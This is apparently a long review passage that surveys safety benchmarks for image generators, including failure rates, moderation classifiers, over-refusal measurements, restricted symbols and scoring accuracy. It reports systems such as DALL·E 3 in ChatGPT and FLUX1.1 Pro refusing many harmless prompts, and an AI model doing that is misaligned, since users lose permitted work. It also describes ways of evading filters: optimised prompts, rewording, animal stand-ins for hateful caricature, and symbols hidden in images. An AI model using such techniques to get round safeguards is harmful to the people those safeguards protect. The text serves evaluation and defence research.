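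None of the three tools was useful for detecting stereotypes. On hate speech, Amazon's tool had no false positives but found only 6.8% of the cases. ShieldGemma found 56.0%, with more than three false positives for every correct flag. OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma have no category for stereotypes or hate speech, so the researchers used the highest score each tool gave in any category.

OpenAI's figure for sexual images is low partly because the researchers counted an image as flagged only when its score passed 0.5. The tool gives a randomly chosen sexual image a higher score than a randomly chosen non-sexual one about 92% of the time, so a platform could catch many more sexual images by lowering the cut-off, though it would also get more false alarms.

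The annotators also judged whether each image could pass for a photograph. They rated 30.9% of FLUX.1-dev's harmful images as clearly realistic, about half the share for its safe images. They gave the same rating to 1.7% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's harmful images. A model that almost always generates the requested gore may therefore be poor at producing fake news photographs of it.

### Current open-weight models

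Newer models are no less likely to generate sexual or violent images. In *InGuard*, a paper from Alibaba, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models released in 2025 and 2026 on a set of 10,000 prompts called RevGen. They collected real images from the internet and had a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, describe each one as a prompt in English and in Chinese. They expected descriptions of real pictures to be more varied and concrete than prompts a language model makes up.

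The models made one image per prompt, and a large vision-language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, labelled the images. People checked about 1,000 of its labels and found over 98% correct.

The share of images from pornographic prompts that counted as pornographic ranged from 30.50% for Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2-klein to 76.92% for Tencent's HunyuanImage-2.1. For gore, the range was 71.72% to 90.97%. Prompts without sexual or gory content produced such images at most 3.2% of the time.

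The pornographic prompts include requests for lingerie or see-through fabric, but an image counts as pornographic only if it shows nipples, genitals or a sexual act. A model could follow some of these prompts exactly and still be scored as safe, so the rates understate how often the models drew what the prompt described. The rule for gore is much looser, and any amount of recognisable blood counts, as do skeletons and zombies.

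RevGen also tests five protected characters by name. The range across the five models was:

- Doraemon: 82.60% to 94.00%
- SpongeBob SquarePants: 72.26% to 90.62%
- Minions: 65.20% to 93.40%
- Snow White: 36.95% to 65.86%
- Elsa, from *Frozen*: 21.60% to 67.40%

The labelling rule requires a close match with the classic design, so an image fails if the headpiece is missing or the hairstyle is wrong. This probably lowers the figures for Snow White and Elsa, who are drawn as ordinary young women and are recognisable by their hair and costume. Wang and colleagues caution that training data, model design and the labelling model's ability to recognise the characters could all affect the figures.

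The controls included prompts for other characters from the same stories and for lookalikes, such as a round blue robot animal that isn't Doraemon. Across these prompts and those with no protected character, fewer than one image in a thousand showed one of the five characters.

### Why the rates differ so much

Three studies tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, using different prompts, scorers and definitions of "unsafe". Giakoumoglou and colleagues found rates of 36% for sexual prompts and 98% for gore. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reports 28.0% for a small set of detailed unsafe prompts. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) got harmful images from 81.5% of violent prompts and 60.3% of sexual ones, even with an image filter switched on.

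Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the prompts. They ran the pornographic prompts from six benchmarks through the same five models and labelled every image in the same way. Apart from RevGen and T2ISafety, they used:

- I2P, which consists of prompts that real users wrote
- Six-CD, which keeps a prompt only if it gave an unsafe image in at least four of five tries
- MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, whose creators used an algorithm to tune the wording against older models

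| Prompt set | Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen-Image-2512 | HunyuanImage-2.1 | FLUX.2-klein | InternVL-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 16.5% | 4.3% | 12.8% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 11.2% | 2.7% | 25.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| T2ISafety | 16.0% | 12.8% | 19.2% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| Six-CD | 46.3% | 26.1% | 55.3% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 50.0% | 44.8% | 60.3% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| RevGen | 64.1% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 30.5% | 47.1% |

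Across the six prompt sets, each model's highest unsafe rate is about six to forty times its lowest. The choice of model usually matters less, since on five of the sets the worst model's rate is at most about seven times the best model's. A result such as "3% unsafe" or "50% unsafe" for FLUX.2-klein therefore depends more on the prompts than on the model.

The choice of prompts can also change how the models rank. FLUX.2-klein has the lowest rate on five sets but the second highest on Ring-A-Bell. This may be partly due to chance, since the Ring-A-Bell percentages are consistent with only 58 images for most models and 36 for FLUX.2-klein. But the increase in FLUX.2-klein's rate from 11.2% on Six-CD to 52.8% on Ring-A-Bell is too large to be due to chance alone.

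Some models score as safe because they don't understand the prompt. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compares two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five unified models on 1,184 prompts, including the Lexica, 4chan and template sets from *Unsafe Diffusion*. The unified models generally had higher unsafe rates. On the detailed template prompts, for instance, their rates ranged from 30.0% to 61.3%, compared with 28.0% and 20.0% for the two Stable Diffusion models.

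Many of the Stable Diffusion images were broken, with black patches, garbled lettering or meaningless shapes. To test whether unsafe words were the cause, the researchers made harmless copies of 50 of the 4chan prompts, replacing the offensive words but keeping the sentence structure. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images 80.0% of the time for the unsafe prompts and 75.5% for the harmless copies. No unified model exceeded 5.5% on either set. Since the harmless copies failed almost as often, the cause was evidently the slang and tangled grammar of the posts.

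The scorer counted 99.4% of the damaged images from the unsafe prompts as safe. If four-fifths of a model's images are unrecognisable and count as safe, its unsafe rate can hardly go above 20%, even if all the rest are unsafe. Giakoumoglou and colleagues gave the same model plain scene descriptions, which it could follow, and its gore rate was 98%.

The prompt's language has the same effect. When the researchers translated the detailed template prompts into Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models scored zero, so testing only in Chinese would have made them look perfectly safe. Three of the unified models scored between 18% and 24% on the same translated prompts.

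Some of SDXL's good results may also come from following prompts poorly. It had the lowest unsafe rate on T2ISafety's toxicity prompts and on both the sexual and gore prompts in the news-caption test. Of the five models in the news-caption test, it also scored lowest on an automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt, even for harmless captions.

Different definitions of unsafe content push the rates in different directions. Giakoumoglou and colleagues classify a suggestive pose in revealing clothes as mild sexual content and therefore unsafe, but it is safe under RevGen's rules. A few drops of blood count as gore under RevGen's rules, while the Greek annotators might rate them as only mild.

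The choice of scorer affects measured rates even when the definitions are similar. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* uses OpenAI's moderation tool, which detected 30.4% of the sexual images in the news-caption test, so the paper's rates for sexual content are probably too low. In OVERT, three vision-language models were given each image with its prompt and voted on it. Cheng and colleagues included the prompt because privacy violations or discrimination may not be visible in the picture alone. But a harmful prompt may also make the models more likely to label an ambiguous picture harmful.

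Filters can make a bigger difference than any of this. Without safeguards, 43% to 56% of all RevGen prompts, including harmless ones, produced an unsafe image. When Wang and colleagues added a conventional prompt filter and image filter, the failure rate dropped to between 1.2% and 3.0%. They trained both filters on data made the same way as the test prompts, so the filters would probably do worse on requests written in a different style.

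The image checker that Cheng and colleagues attached to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large blocked only 3.0% of their harmful prompts, and 80.5% still produced a harmful image. The checker looks mainly for sexual content, but it blocked only 16.5% of the sexual prompts. Because filters can be this weak, results reported with "filters on" mean little unless the study names the filters.

### Harmless prompts refused

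OVERT measures how often systems refuse harmless prompts, an error Cheng and colleagues call over-refusal. Failure rates alone don't reveal this error, since a system that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero and be useless. The benchmark has 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 harmful ones, across nine categories including violence, sexual content, privacy and illegal activities.

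The researchers built it by taking harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse and having a language model turn them into requests for pictures. For violence and discrimination, the model wrote new prompts instead. The researchers removed prompts that the same model judged harmful, then checked a sample of the rest by hand. In every category, people agreed that more than 92% of the prompts labelled harmless were harmless.

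In the last step, the researchers ran each prompt eight times through Chameleon, an open-weight model from Meta, and kept the ones it often refused. The refusal rates therefore apply to prompts chosen to trigger refusals and don't measure how often an ordinary user meets a refusal.

The table below gives the averages over the nine categories. The harmless column comes from a smaller sample of 1,800 prompts, and the ChatGPT row from 100 prompts per category.

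| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts with no harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with image checker | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues tested two versions of DALL·E 3, and the ChatGPT version refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts as the other. They suspect that OpenAI set stricter rules for the general public than for developers.

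They conclude that there is a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Across models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of responding safely to harmful ones had a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. Some correlation is expected, because every refusal of a harmful prompt counts as a safe response. Across the five averages in the table, the correlation is only 0.7, because DALL·E 3's developer version refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and was also safer than both. Better filters can evidently improve safety or usefulness without reducing the other.

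Refusal rates by category show how well each system distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. For sexual content, DALL·E 3's developer version refused 98.5% of the harmful prompts and 34.0% of the harmless ones. Imagen 3 refused all of the harmful prompts, but also 68.0% of the harmless ones. For violent content, FLUX1.1 Pro, run at its lowest safety tolerance setting, refused 97.0% of the harmful prompts and 86.5% of the harmless ones, so its filter seems to have reacted to violent subject matter and hardly to whether the prompt was harmful.

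FLUX1.1 Pro refused harmless prompts about illegal activities more often than harmful ones (72.5% against 58.4%), a gap too large to be chance. ChatGPT also refused more of the harmless prompts (74% against 67%), but that gap could be chance. In one pair of prompts, a request to design a video-game scene about planning drug-smuggling routes was refused, while a request for a realistic version of the scene was accepted.

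Cheng and colleagues also had a language model reword the harmless prompts to avoid refusals. For prompts related to illegal activities, this cut ChatGPT's refusals from 74% to 3%. But people judged that only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning, so users would often have received a picture of something else.

All the systems in OVERT date from 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues provide newer figures, but for filters they built themselves, not released products. They took the RevGen requests where both the prompt and the unfiltered image were safe, and counted how often a safeguard blocked the request or changed the image so that it no longer matched the request. The conventional pair of filters did this to between 9.3% and 10.6% of the requests.

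Their own system, InGuard, works inside the image model. It grades the prompt using the numbers the model has already converted it into, and blocks the worst requests. For borderline requests, it adjusts those numbers to steer the picture away from the forbidden content. About halfway through the removal of noise, it estimates what the finished picture will look like and stops generation if the estimate looks unsafe. InGuard blocked or altered between 2.6% and 4.5% of the harmless requests, and its failure rate was equal to or slightly lower than that of the conventional filters.

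Both sets of figures leave out the many prompts that sounded risky but produced a safe image. The conventional prompt filter flagged between 35% and 47% of all prompts that would have led to a safe image. Whether blocking such a prompt is a mistake depends on whether the standard applies to the prompt or the image. OVERT judges the prompt, and by that standard it is correct to block a request for pornography even if the model would have drawn a clothed person.

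## Benchmark experiments on restricted symbols

Restricted symbols are harder to score than blood or nudity, which are usually recognisable from a picture alone. The same emblem can be a threat in one picture and a museum exhibit in another.

### The kinds of restricted symbol

The most familiar restricted symbols are extremist and terrorist insignia, such as the swastika and the flag of Islamic State (ISIS). Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, has produced Nazi and ISIS imagery. Testers can start from public registers, which list many of these emblems. For *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) used several, including the Anti-Defamation League's database of hate symbols, German intelligence reports on the symbols of banned organisations, and a Canadian law of June 2026 that specifies hate and terrorist symbols.

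Testers have to judge the whole scene to identify hateful caricature, because it has no fixed shape. It demeans a group through exaggerated features, stereotyped settings or animal imagery, as when Nazi propaganda drew Jewish people as rats.

Many countries limit the misuse of flags, coats of arms and official seals, and some punish mockery of their leaders. Companies may also avoid political pictures because these images cause controversy.

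Objections to images of protected characters and logos are usually about ownership rather than offence. A recognisable picture isn't necessarily unlawful, and Hoag and colleagues warn against treating their results on logos and characters as legal findings.

It is also hard to keep protected characters out of a model by choosing its training data. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and two Marvel heroes generated by CommonCanvas-XL-C, a model trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. The paper prints a related training picture beside each example, so the model may have learned the characters from photographs of costumes or toys, which a photographer can license without owning the character. These are individual examples made with different settings, so they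 cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

### Why the shape does not settle the matter

The meaning of a swastika depends on its context. It is an ancient sign of good fortune on a Hindu or Buddhist temple. A picture of a Nazi flag in a history lesson helps explain what happened, while the same emblem on a banner at a present-day rally promotes Nazism. Even Germany's strict legal ban on public use of the Nazi emblem makes exceptions for teaching, research and art.

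Written policies for classifiers often leave out the context that makes a symbol hateful. The hate policy in *SafeVision* (2025), an image moderation system, covers images that express or promote hate, but its examples are mostly bare symbols, including the swastika, the Celtic cross, and the skull and crossbones. Celtic crosses stand in many Irish churchyards, and a skull and crossbones may just mean poison or pirates. A classifier that flagged every image containing a listed symbol would flag many harmless pictures.

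The hate prompts in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) include a museum display of banned symbols with educational plaques, a university lecture on symbols, and a book that analyses hate symbols from the Second World War. A model that draws the museum as requested has to show a banned symbol, and whether that counts as a failure depends on the scoring rule.

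*DETONATE* (2025) tries to separate such cases by classifying an image as explicitly hateful if it is hateful regardless of the prompt, and implicitly hateful if it is hateful only when read with the prompt. The prompt can show what the user wanted, but someone who later sees the image on social media won't see the prompt. The implicit category is therefore more useful for assessing the request than the effect on viewers.

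Viewers in different countries may also read the same picture differently. Jang and colleagues built 10,709 prompts for scenes that look ordinary in most places but carry a harmful meaning in one of six regions. Each meaning had to appear in at least two independent sources, and a native speaker from the region confirmed that each prompt was harmful there. For comparison, the researchers kept 2,648 prompts whose harm can be recognized without local knowledge.

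They then had a language model rate each scene from 0 to 10 for a specified type of harm, once with a persona and background knowledge from the relevant region and once without. The model worked from an outline of the prompt, not a generated image. The average rating was 7.74 with the regional persona and knowledge and 6.92 without them, a gap of 0.82 points. On the comparison prompts, the gap was −0.02.

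A gap of 0.82 is modest, but the model had been told which type of harm to look for, so an ordinary filter would probably miss more. For the East Asian prompts, the average was 7.67 with East Asian knowledge, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with European knowledge, so the increase came from having the right knowledge rather than from the persona alone. One weakness is that the political and religious categories, where local symbols matter most, have no comparison prompts, but the gap was still 0.62 without those categories.

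Jang and colleagues also sent some of the regional prompts to five image generators with their filters on, and 96.3% got past both the text and image filters. Most of the scenes are harmless in most of the world, and a filter that blocked them everywhere would refuse many reasonable requests, so not all of these results are simple filter failures.

### Political images, characters and logos

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) based the risk categories in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* on what companies forbid. They compared the policies of four image generators (DALL·E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and FLUX) with those of Microsoft, Meta and Google, and derived six categories with 14 subcategories. They presented the benchmark at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2026.

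Its two political subcategories are political figures and "political metaphor", which means criticism or opinion expressed through symbols. It has no separate category for state emblems. The copyright subcategories are logos and cartoon characters. For these, the researchers collected pictures of 143 Disney characters, 60 Pokémon and the logos of 200 companies, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn them into about 2,000 prompts.

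The researchers began with 12,251 prompts across all categories. GPT-4o improved the wording of most of them and proposed categories, which people checked. After removing near-duplicates, they ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, and people discarded those whose images lacked the intended content. For the remaining 6,432 prompts, people recorded which visible elements made the images risky.

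Zhang and colleagues then tested eight open-weight models, making two images per prompt. A vision-language model checked each image for the recorded elements, and a prompt counted as a failure if either image contained them.

| Model | Political figures | Political metaphor | Logos | Cartoon characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 91.4% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 82.6% |
| PixArt-α | 83.3% | 86.0% | 52.9% | 82.4% |
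| SDXL | 92.0% | 88.8% | 82.2% | 94.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 92.4% | 84.6% | 96.5% | 87.8% |
| CogView4 | 95.0% | 87.6% | 97.0% | 85.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 96.5% | 93.8% | 98.2% | 90.3% |
| Janus-Pro | 82.6% | 90.6% | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| HiDream | 94.5% | 88.0% | 96.8% | 90.8% |

These rates are high partly because Zhang and colleagues removed prompts that didn't work. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are at a particular disadvantage because they were the two models used to select the prompts, and testing reused the same random seeds, which fix the starting noise. The other six models weren't used for selection but mostly scored about as high, so the general result doesn't depend on this flaw.

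The researchers conclude that more capable models carry greater risk. The logo results support this. The five newer models in the lower part of the table all scored above 90%, while the other three scored between 52.9% and 82.2%. Newer models are better at rendering text, and many logos contain text. But the political metaphor results show hardly any trend. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest model, scored slightly higher than HiDream, which the researchers rank as the most capable.

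The definition of political risk is also very broad. It covers satire and any picture of a political leader or public official, even an official portrait. A rate of 96.5% for political figures therefore mostly shows that Stable Diffusion 3 can draw politicians when asked, which a newspaper cartoonist might find useful. It doesn't measure how often the model produces deceptive pictures of them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Filters for sexual or violent images were of little use against symbols. One reduced the failure rate for political figures from 91.4% to 91.2% and had no effect on logos. A filter that searched prompts for forbidden words reduced the rate for logos from 73.7% to 2.3%, but the researchers had built its list from names in the test prompts. Their figures for this filter also conflict. In one table it recognised 99.8% of prompts about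 political figures, but in another 17.8% of those prompts still produced a risky image.

Prompts deliberately worded to evade filters got past every type of filter at least some of the time.

Concept erasure worked better for politicians than for cartoon characters in the results that Zhang and colleagues published at AAAI. The best method for each reduced the failure rate to 0.5% for politicians and 15.7% for characters. The method that reached 0.5% noticeably damaged the model's other pictures, while another reached 5.9% for politicians with much less damage.

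The researchers attribute the difficulty with characters to their varied appearance. Another possible reason is that some of the tested characters were not on the keyword list, since the researchers gave the methods 50 keywords for copyright but had collected more than 200 characters.

### Hateful caricature with animals

*AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safeguards recognise hateful scenes in which animals stand in for people. One AI-generated picture of this kind, which mocked Black women by showing a gorilla in a pink wig, had 3.9 million views on TikTok before it was removed.

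The researchers collected 792 images posted on 4chan's political board in the first half of March 2026, without searching for particular words or groups. Two annotators reviewed each image independently. They kept only the 35 images that both agreed demeaned a social group through a visual scene describable in words and didn't depend mainly on written text for their meaning. The annotators were told to ignore whether current models could draw the scene, so these prompts weren't selected for success, unlike those in T2I-RiskyPrompt, where such selection raised the rates.

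Chu and colleagues wrote a description of each scene and replaced the people with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu, a popular toy monster. The English and Chinese versions together made 350 text prompts.

They also tested image editing and conversation, using 30 hateful images of people from Wikimedia Commons for both. In the editing task, the model had to replace the people with one of the five characters and keep the scene. In the conversation task, it had to do the same and then change the characters' poses in response to a second request.

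The researchers ran every item three times on eight models for text prompts, seven for editing and three for conversation, a total of 14,250 scheduled queries. At least two people labelled each image, and a third settled disagreements. The models returned images for 92.1% of the queries, and 95.9% of those images were hateful, so the failure rate was 88.3%.

The first two annotators agreed on 96.0% of the images. Even if every disputed image counted as harmless, the failure rate would be about 86%. A shared bias is harder to exclude, because the annotators had seen the human versions of the scenes and knew which stereotypes to expect. Someone who saw one of the cat pictures without that background might not recognise it as hateful.

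For text prompts, GPT Image 2 had a failure rate of 66.6%, and the other seven models had rates from 94.0% to 99.3%. The next table compares the three models tested on all three tasks.

| Model | Text prompts that returned an image | Failure rate, text | Failure rate, editing | Failure rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 66.6% | 66.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.0% | 98.6% | 79.8% | 78.4% |
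| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97.6% | 97.2% | 84.0% | 81.1% |

GPT Image 2's advantage on text prompts came entirely from returning fewer images, since every image it did return was hateful. The missing images may not all be refusals, because the study didn't separate refusals from other failures. In the conversation task, an image also counted as missing if the researchers never sent the second request because the first had failed.

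The choice of character made some difference. GPT Image 2 returned an image for only 54.3% of the text prompts with pigs, compared with 67.1% to 73.8% for the other characters. Some models drew a Labrador dog instead of Labubu, seemingly because they didn't recognize the name. Gemini 2.5 Flash drew human or human-like figures in about half of its Labubu edits, often keeping the hateful scene.

GPT Image 2 also performed differently in the two languages, with a failure rate of 55.8% in English and 77.3% in Chinese. For each of the other models, the share of text prompts that returned an image differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between the languages. A safeguard that works less well in Chinese would explain GPT Image 2's gap, but Chu and colleagues had no access to the system's internal filters and don't claim to know the cause. In an earlier study, Stable Diffusion 3.5 looked safer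 in Chinese because it couldn't follow Chinese prompts, which GPT Image 2 evidently can.

### What 35 scenes can support

The text task's 8,400 queries all reuse the same 35 scenes. Repeating a scene with another animal or in another language adds little evidence about how a model would handle a different scene. The margin of error for GPT Image 2's rate of 66.6% is therefore between 3 and 16 percentage points, depending on how closely the results within each scene agree. The other models' lead is too large to be due to chance, but small differences between them could be.

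The scenes also cover few groups. Sixteen target Black people, nine Asian people, six Muslims and four Jewish people. The image sets for editing and conversation appear to include only one scene that targets Muslims, so the study can't show which communities the safeguards protect best. Because the scenes came mainly from English-language sources, the Chinese prompts test stereotypes translated from those sources rather than the ones that circulate in China.

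The screening favoured scenes that had an obvious meaning and could be described briefly. This may partly explain why the rates are so much higher than the 43.6% that Giakoumoglou and colleagues found for prompts about harmful stereotypes. More ambiguous scenes might produce fewer images that annotators label hateful, but such scenes might also be harder for filters to catch.

Chu and colleagues show that models often draw hateful scenes with animals, but they report no generation rates for the same scenes with people. Their results therefore do not show whether replacing people with animals makes the models more likely to comply.

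### Recognising the animal images

The evidence that animals make a difference is stronger for detection. Chu and colleagues ran five detectors on 4,370 of the hateful images and measured recall, the share of images each detector flagged. They had first tested the detectors on the 30 original Wikimedia images of people. The middle column of this table covers the edited versions of those originals.

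| Detector | Original images of people | Edited images with characters | All 4,370 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 76.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| Q16 | 80% | 65.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| LlavaGuard | 70% | 37.5% | 28.0% |

Every detector did worse on the edited images. The researchers caution against comparing recall across different sets of images, and there were only 30 originals. However, the edits kept the same scenes, and the drop was large for most detectors. Commercial moderation tools from OpenAI and Amazon flagged none of the 30 originals, so the researchers left these tools out of the larger test.

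In a few matched pairs, the researchers looked at which parts of the image influenced Q16 and LlavaGuard, two open-source safety classifiers. Exaggerated facial features contributed to the hateful label when the subject was a person, but much less when the subject was a cat with the same features. This suggests that the classifiers associate the stereotypes with human faces, but a few chosen pairs aren't enough to estimate how often this association causes errors.

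Converting the animals back into people raised recall on a separate test set from 69.2% to 92.7%. Gemini 3.1 Flash first describes the image, then rewrites the description with human characters, and finally judges the rewritten description. A small model that the researchers trained for the task reached 97.2% recall.

The three-step method wrongly flagged only 3 of 3,650 harmless images. But most of the harmless images were everyday scenes with the same characters, which are easy to tell apart from racist caricature. The test doesn't show how the method would treat a museum display of old propaganda or a cartoon that mocks racism.

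### Symbols hidden in pictures and offensive words

A symbol can also be hard to detect because it is hidden in the layout of a picture. The buildings and trees in a landscape, for instance, may form a large emblem when seen from a distance. Qu, Yang and colleagues (*Hate in Plain Sight*, 2025) made 1,860 such images by combining 30 ordinary scenes with 62 hateful messages (23 slurs or slang terms and 39 pictures of symbols). They used Stable Diffusion with an add-on that makes a picture follow a supplied pattern.

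Three annotators found the messages in 1,571 of the 1,860 images (84.5%). The message was visible straight away in 1,031 of these, and became visible in the other 540 only after the researchers blurred or shrank the image. The 84.5% rate is weak evidence of how a model responds to a written request for a hate symbol, because the researchers supplied the symbol themselves. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, which they had switched off, would have blocked only 3.0% of the 1,860 images.

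Q16, the best of six moderation classifiers, flagged 84.6% of the symbols when they were plain but only 24.5% when they were hidden. For words, its rate fell from 69.6% to 20.9%. GPT-4o flagged every plain message but only about 3% of the hidden ones. None of the nine vision-language models flagged more than 10.2% of the hidden words or 9.0% of the hidden symbols, even when told to look for hidden patterns.

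The models had trouble with the illusion itself. When Qu and colleagues hid ordinary digits in pictures and asked what was there, every model identified fewer than 10% of them. Blurring the hateful images and increasing their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70%, which suggests that fine detail had interfered with detection. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

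Offensive words can also appear openly in an image, for example on a sign or a T-shirt. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) presents *ToxicBench*, a benchmark for this problem that combines 437 offensive words with 218 templates for otherwise harmless pictures, such as a panda holding a sign. The 100 words kept for testing give 21,800 test prompts.

Software read the text in each image, and a classifier labelled that text as offensive or not. This combination flagged 90.8% of images from FLUX, 76.4% from Stable Diffusion 3, 64.8% from Infinity, 60.6% from DeepFloyd IF and 49.7% from SDXL. Stable Diffusion's image filter flagged between 27.5% and 46.5% of the images, depending on the model.

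Kumar and colleagues treat the unflagged images as missed detections. Some were, because a person can recognise a misspelled slur that the software can't read. But a model that spells badly may also have failed to produce a recognisable word, so SDXL's low figure could reflect poor spelling as much as poor detection.

The word list also leaves out expressions whose meaning depends on the picture, because the researchers kept only words that a text classifier rated as clearly offensive. They point out that "yellow fever" names a disease on a hospital sign but can refer to a sexual preference when it appears beside people of a certain ethnicity. A filter that checks only the words cannot distinguish these two uses.

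They also tried retraining Stable Diffusion 3 to replace offensive words with similar harmless ones. By their own measure of spelling changes, this altered offensive text more than twice as much as harmless text. On a standard measure of character accuracy, however, the retrained model was much worse at writing both, and its score fell further for harmless words (from 90 to 60) than for offensive ones (from 92.6 to 69.1).

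## How accurate the scoring is

Testers calculate every failure rate from image labels, and every method of labelling makes mistakes. They mostly label images with small classifiers, vision-language models that follow a written policy, face verification programs and human annotators. These methods mislabel different images.

### How classifiers decide

NudeNet checks only for nudity. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a detector that marks the areas of an image showing explicit body parts and a separate classifier that judges the whole image. A tester who uses the detector must decide which body parts count and how confident the program must be to flag one, so two studies that report NudeNet results may have applied different rules.

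Most other small classifiers build on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and an image and a caption that fits it get similar embeddings. A program can therefore check an image against a phrase by measuring the cosine similarity between their embeddings.

Q16 stores two embeddings, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones, and gives each new image the label of the closer one. Its developers made the two by taking the embeddings of two ordinary sentences and adjusting them to separate 2,941 pictures that people had rated for morality. Q16 covers harm and degradation but not sexual content, so researchers often run it with NudeNet and count an image as unsafe if either program flags it, as Xue and colleagues still did in 2026.

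The Stable Diffusion safety checker compares each image with 17 stored concepts, all of them sexual. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the procedure from the code. The checker blacks out an image if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. Three further concepts describe children, and if an image is close to one of them, the checker lowers the thresholds for the 17 sexual concepts.

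Embeddings can also be similar because of associations that have nothing to do with nudity. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. It blocked none when they replaced Trump's name in the prompt with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". A classifier's false positive rate can therefore depend on who is in the picture, which is a problem for any test that involves public figures.

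Vision-language models can take the rules as text. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) present a model of the same name built for this purpose. It receives an image and a policy with nine categories, each listing what an image may and may not show, and returns a rating, a category and a written reason. To teach the model to follow the policy, the researchers took unsafe images, marked the relevant category as permitted, and changed the correct answer to "safe".

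Google's *ShieldGemma 2* receives one image and one policy, and must answer whether the image violates it. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) gives the formula that turns the answer into a score:

score = (Y + α) / (Y + N + 2α)

Y and N reflect how likely the model is to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". When α is zero, the score is the weight of "Yes" as a share of the combined weight of "Yes" and "No". A larger α pulls the score towards 50%. Each platform chooses the score at which it flags an image.

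On Google's own test images, ShieldGemma 2 found about 90% of the violations of each of three policies (sexual content, violence and dangerous content). The test was fairly easy because the images came from the same Google generation pipeline as much of the training data.

Google also relabelled part of the UnsafeBench collection under its own policies, and far fewer images counted as violent or dangerous. Its violence policy forbids only shocking, sensational or gratuitous violence. In the violence test, LlavaGuard used its own policy and flagged 87% of the images that Google labelled harmless, largely because the two policies define violence differently. Giving LlavaGuard Google's policy only reduced this to 60%, compared with 4% for ShieldGemma 2.

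Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifies text and images in chatbot conversations. According to NVIDIA's copy of Meta's description, recall ranged from 41% to 69% and false positive rates from 3% to 11% across Meta's in-house tests of text and images.

### Human labels

Developers measure all of these programs against human labels, which also contain errors. For UnsafeBench, two of the researchers labelled each image and a third settled disagreements. Their kappa was 0.47, which indicates moderate agreement, compared with the 0.85 that Giakoumoglou and colleagues' annotators reached for sex and violence. When people agree only moderately, some of a classifier's apparent mistakes are images that the majority could easily have labelled differently.

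Qu and colleagues also excluded images they could not label as safe or unsafe, such as blurry ones. These made up 29% of the generated images and 13% of the web images. Excluding them makes the test cleaner but also easier than real moderation, particularly for generated images.

### Comparing faces

Face verification programs such as ArcFace, which ImplicitBench used, also compare lists of numbers, but they are trained to respond only to identity. The program first finds the face in each picture and lines up its features. Training makes the lists more similar for photographs of the same person and less similar for photographs of different people. The program counts two faces as a match if the similarity of their lists passes a threshold.

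The threshold has a large effect on the result. Suppose that 500 of a model's 1,000 images really show the celebrity and the other 500 show somebody else. The error rates in this table are invented:

| Threshold | Likenesses found | Other faces wrongly matched | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 6% | 48% |
| Medium | 75% | 1% | 38% |
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |

The true rate is 50% in every row. A stricter threshold avoids false matches but misses more real likenesses. If a study doesn't give its threshold, readers can't tell which row applies to it.

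Face-recognition programs trained on photographs can miss likenesses in drawn and stylised pictures. A caricature exaggerates features that stay the same across photographs of a person, and a program may not detect a face in a loose sketch at all. An image model that tends to draw politicians as cartoons could therefore get a low score for likenesses even though viewers would recognise them. If the concern is harm to the person depicted, human recognition is the better standard for such pictures.

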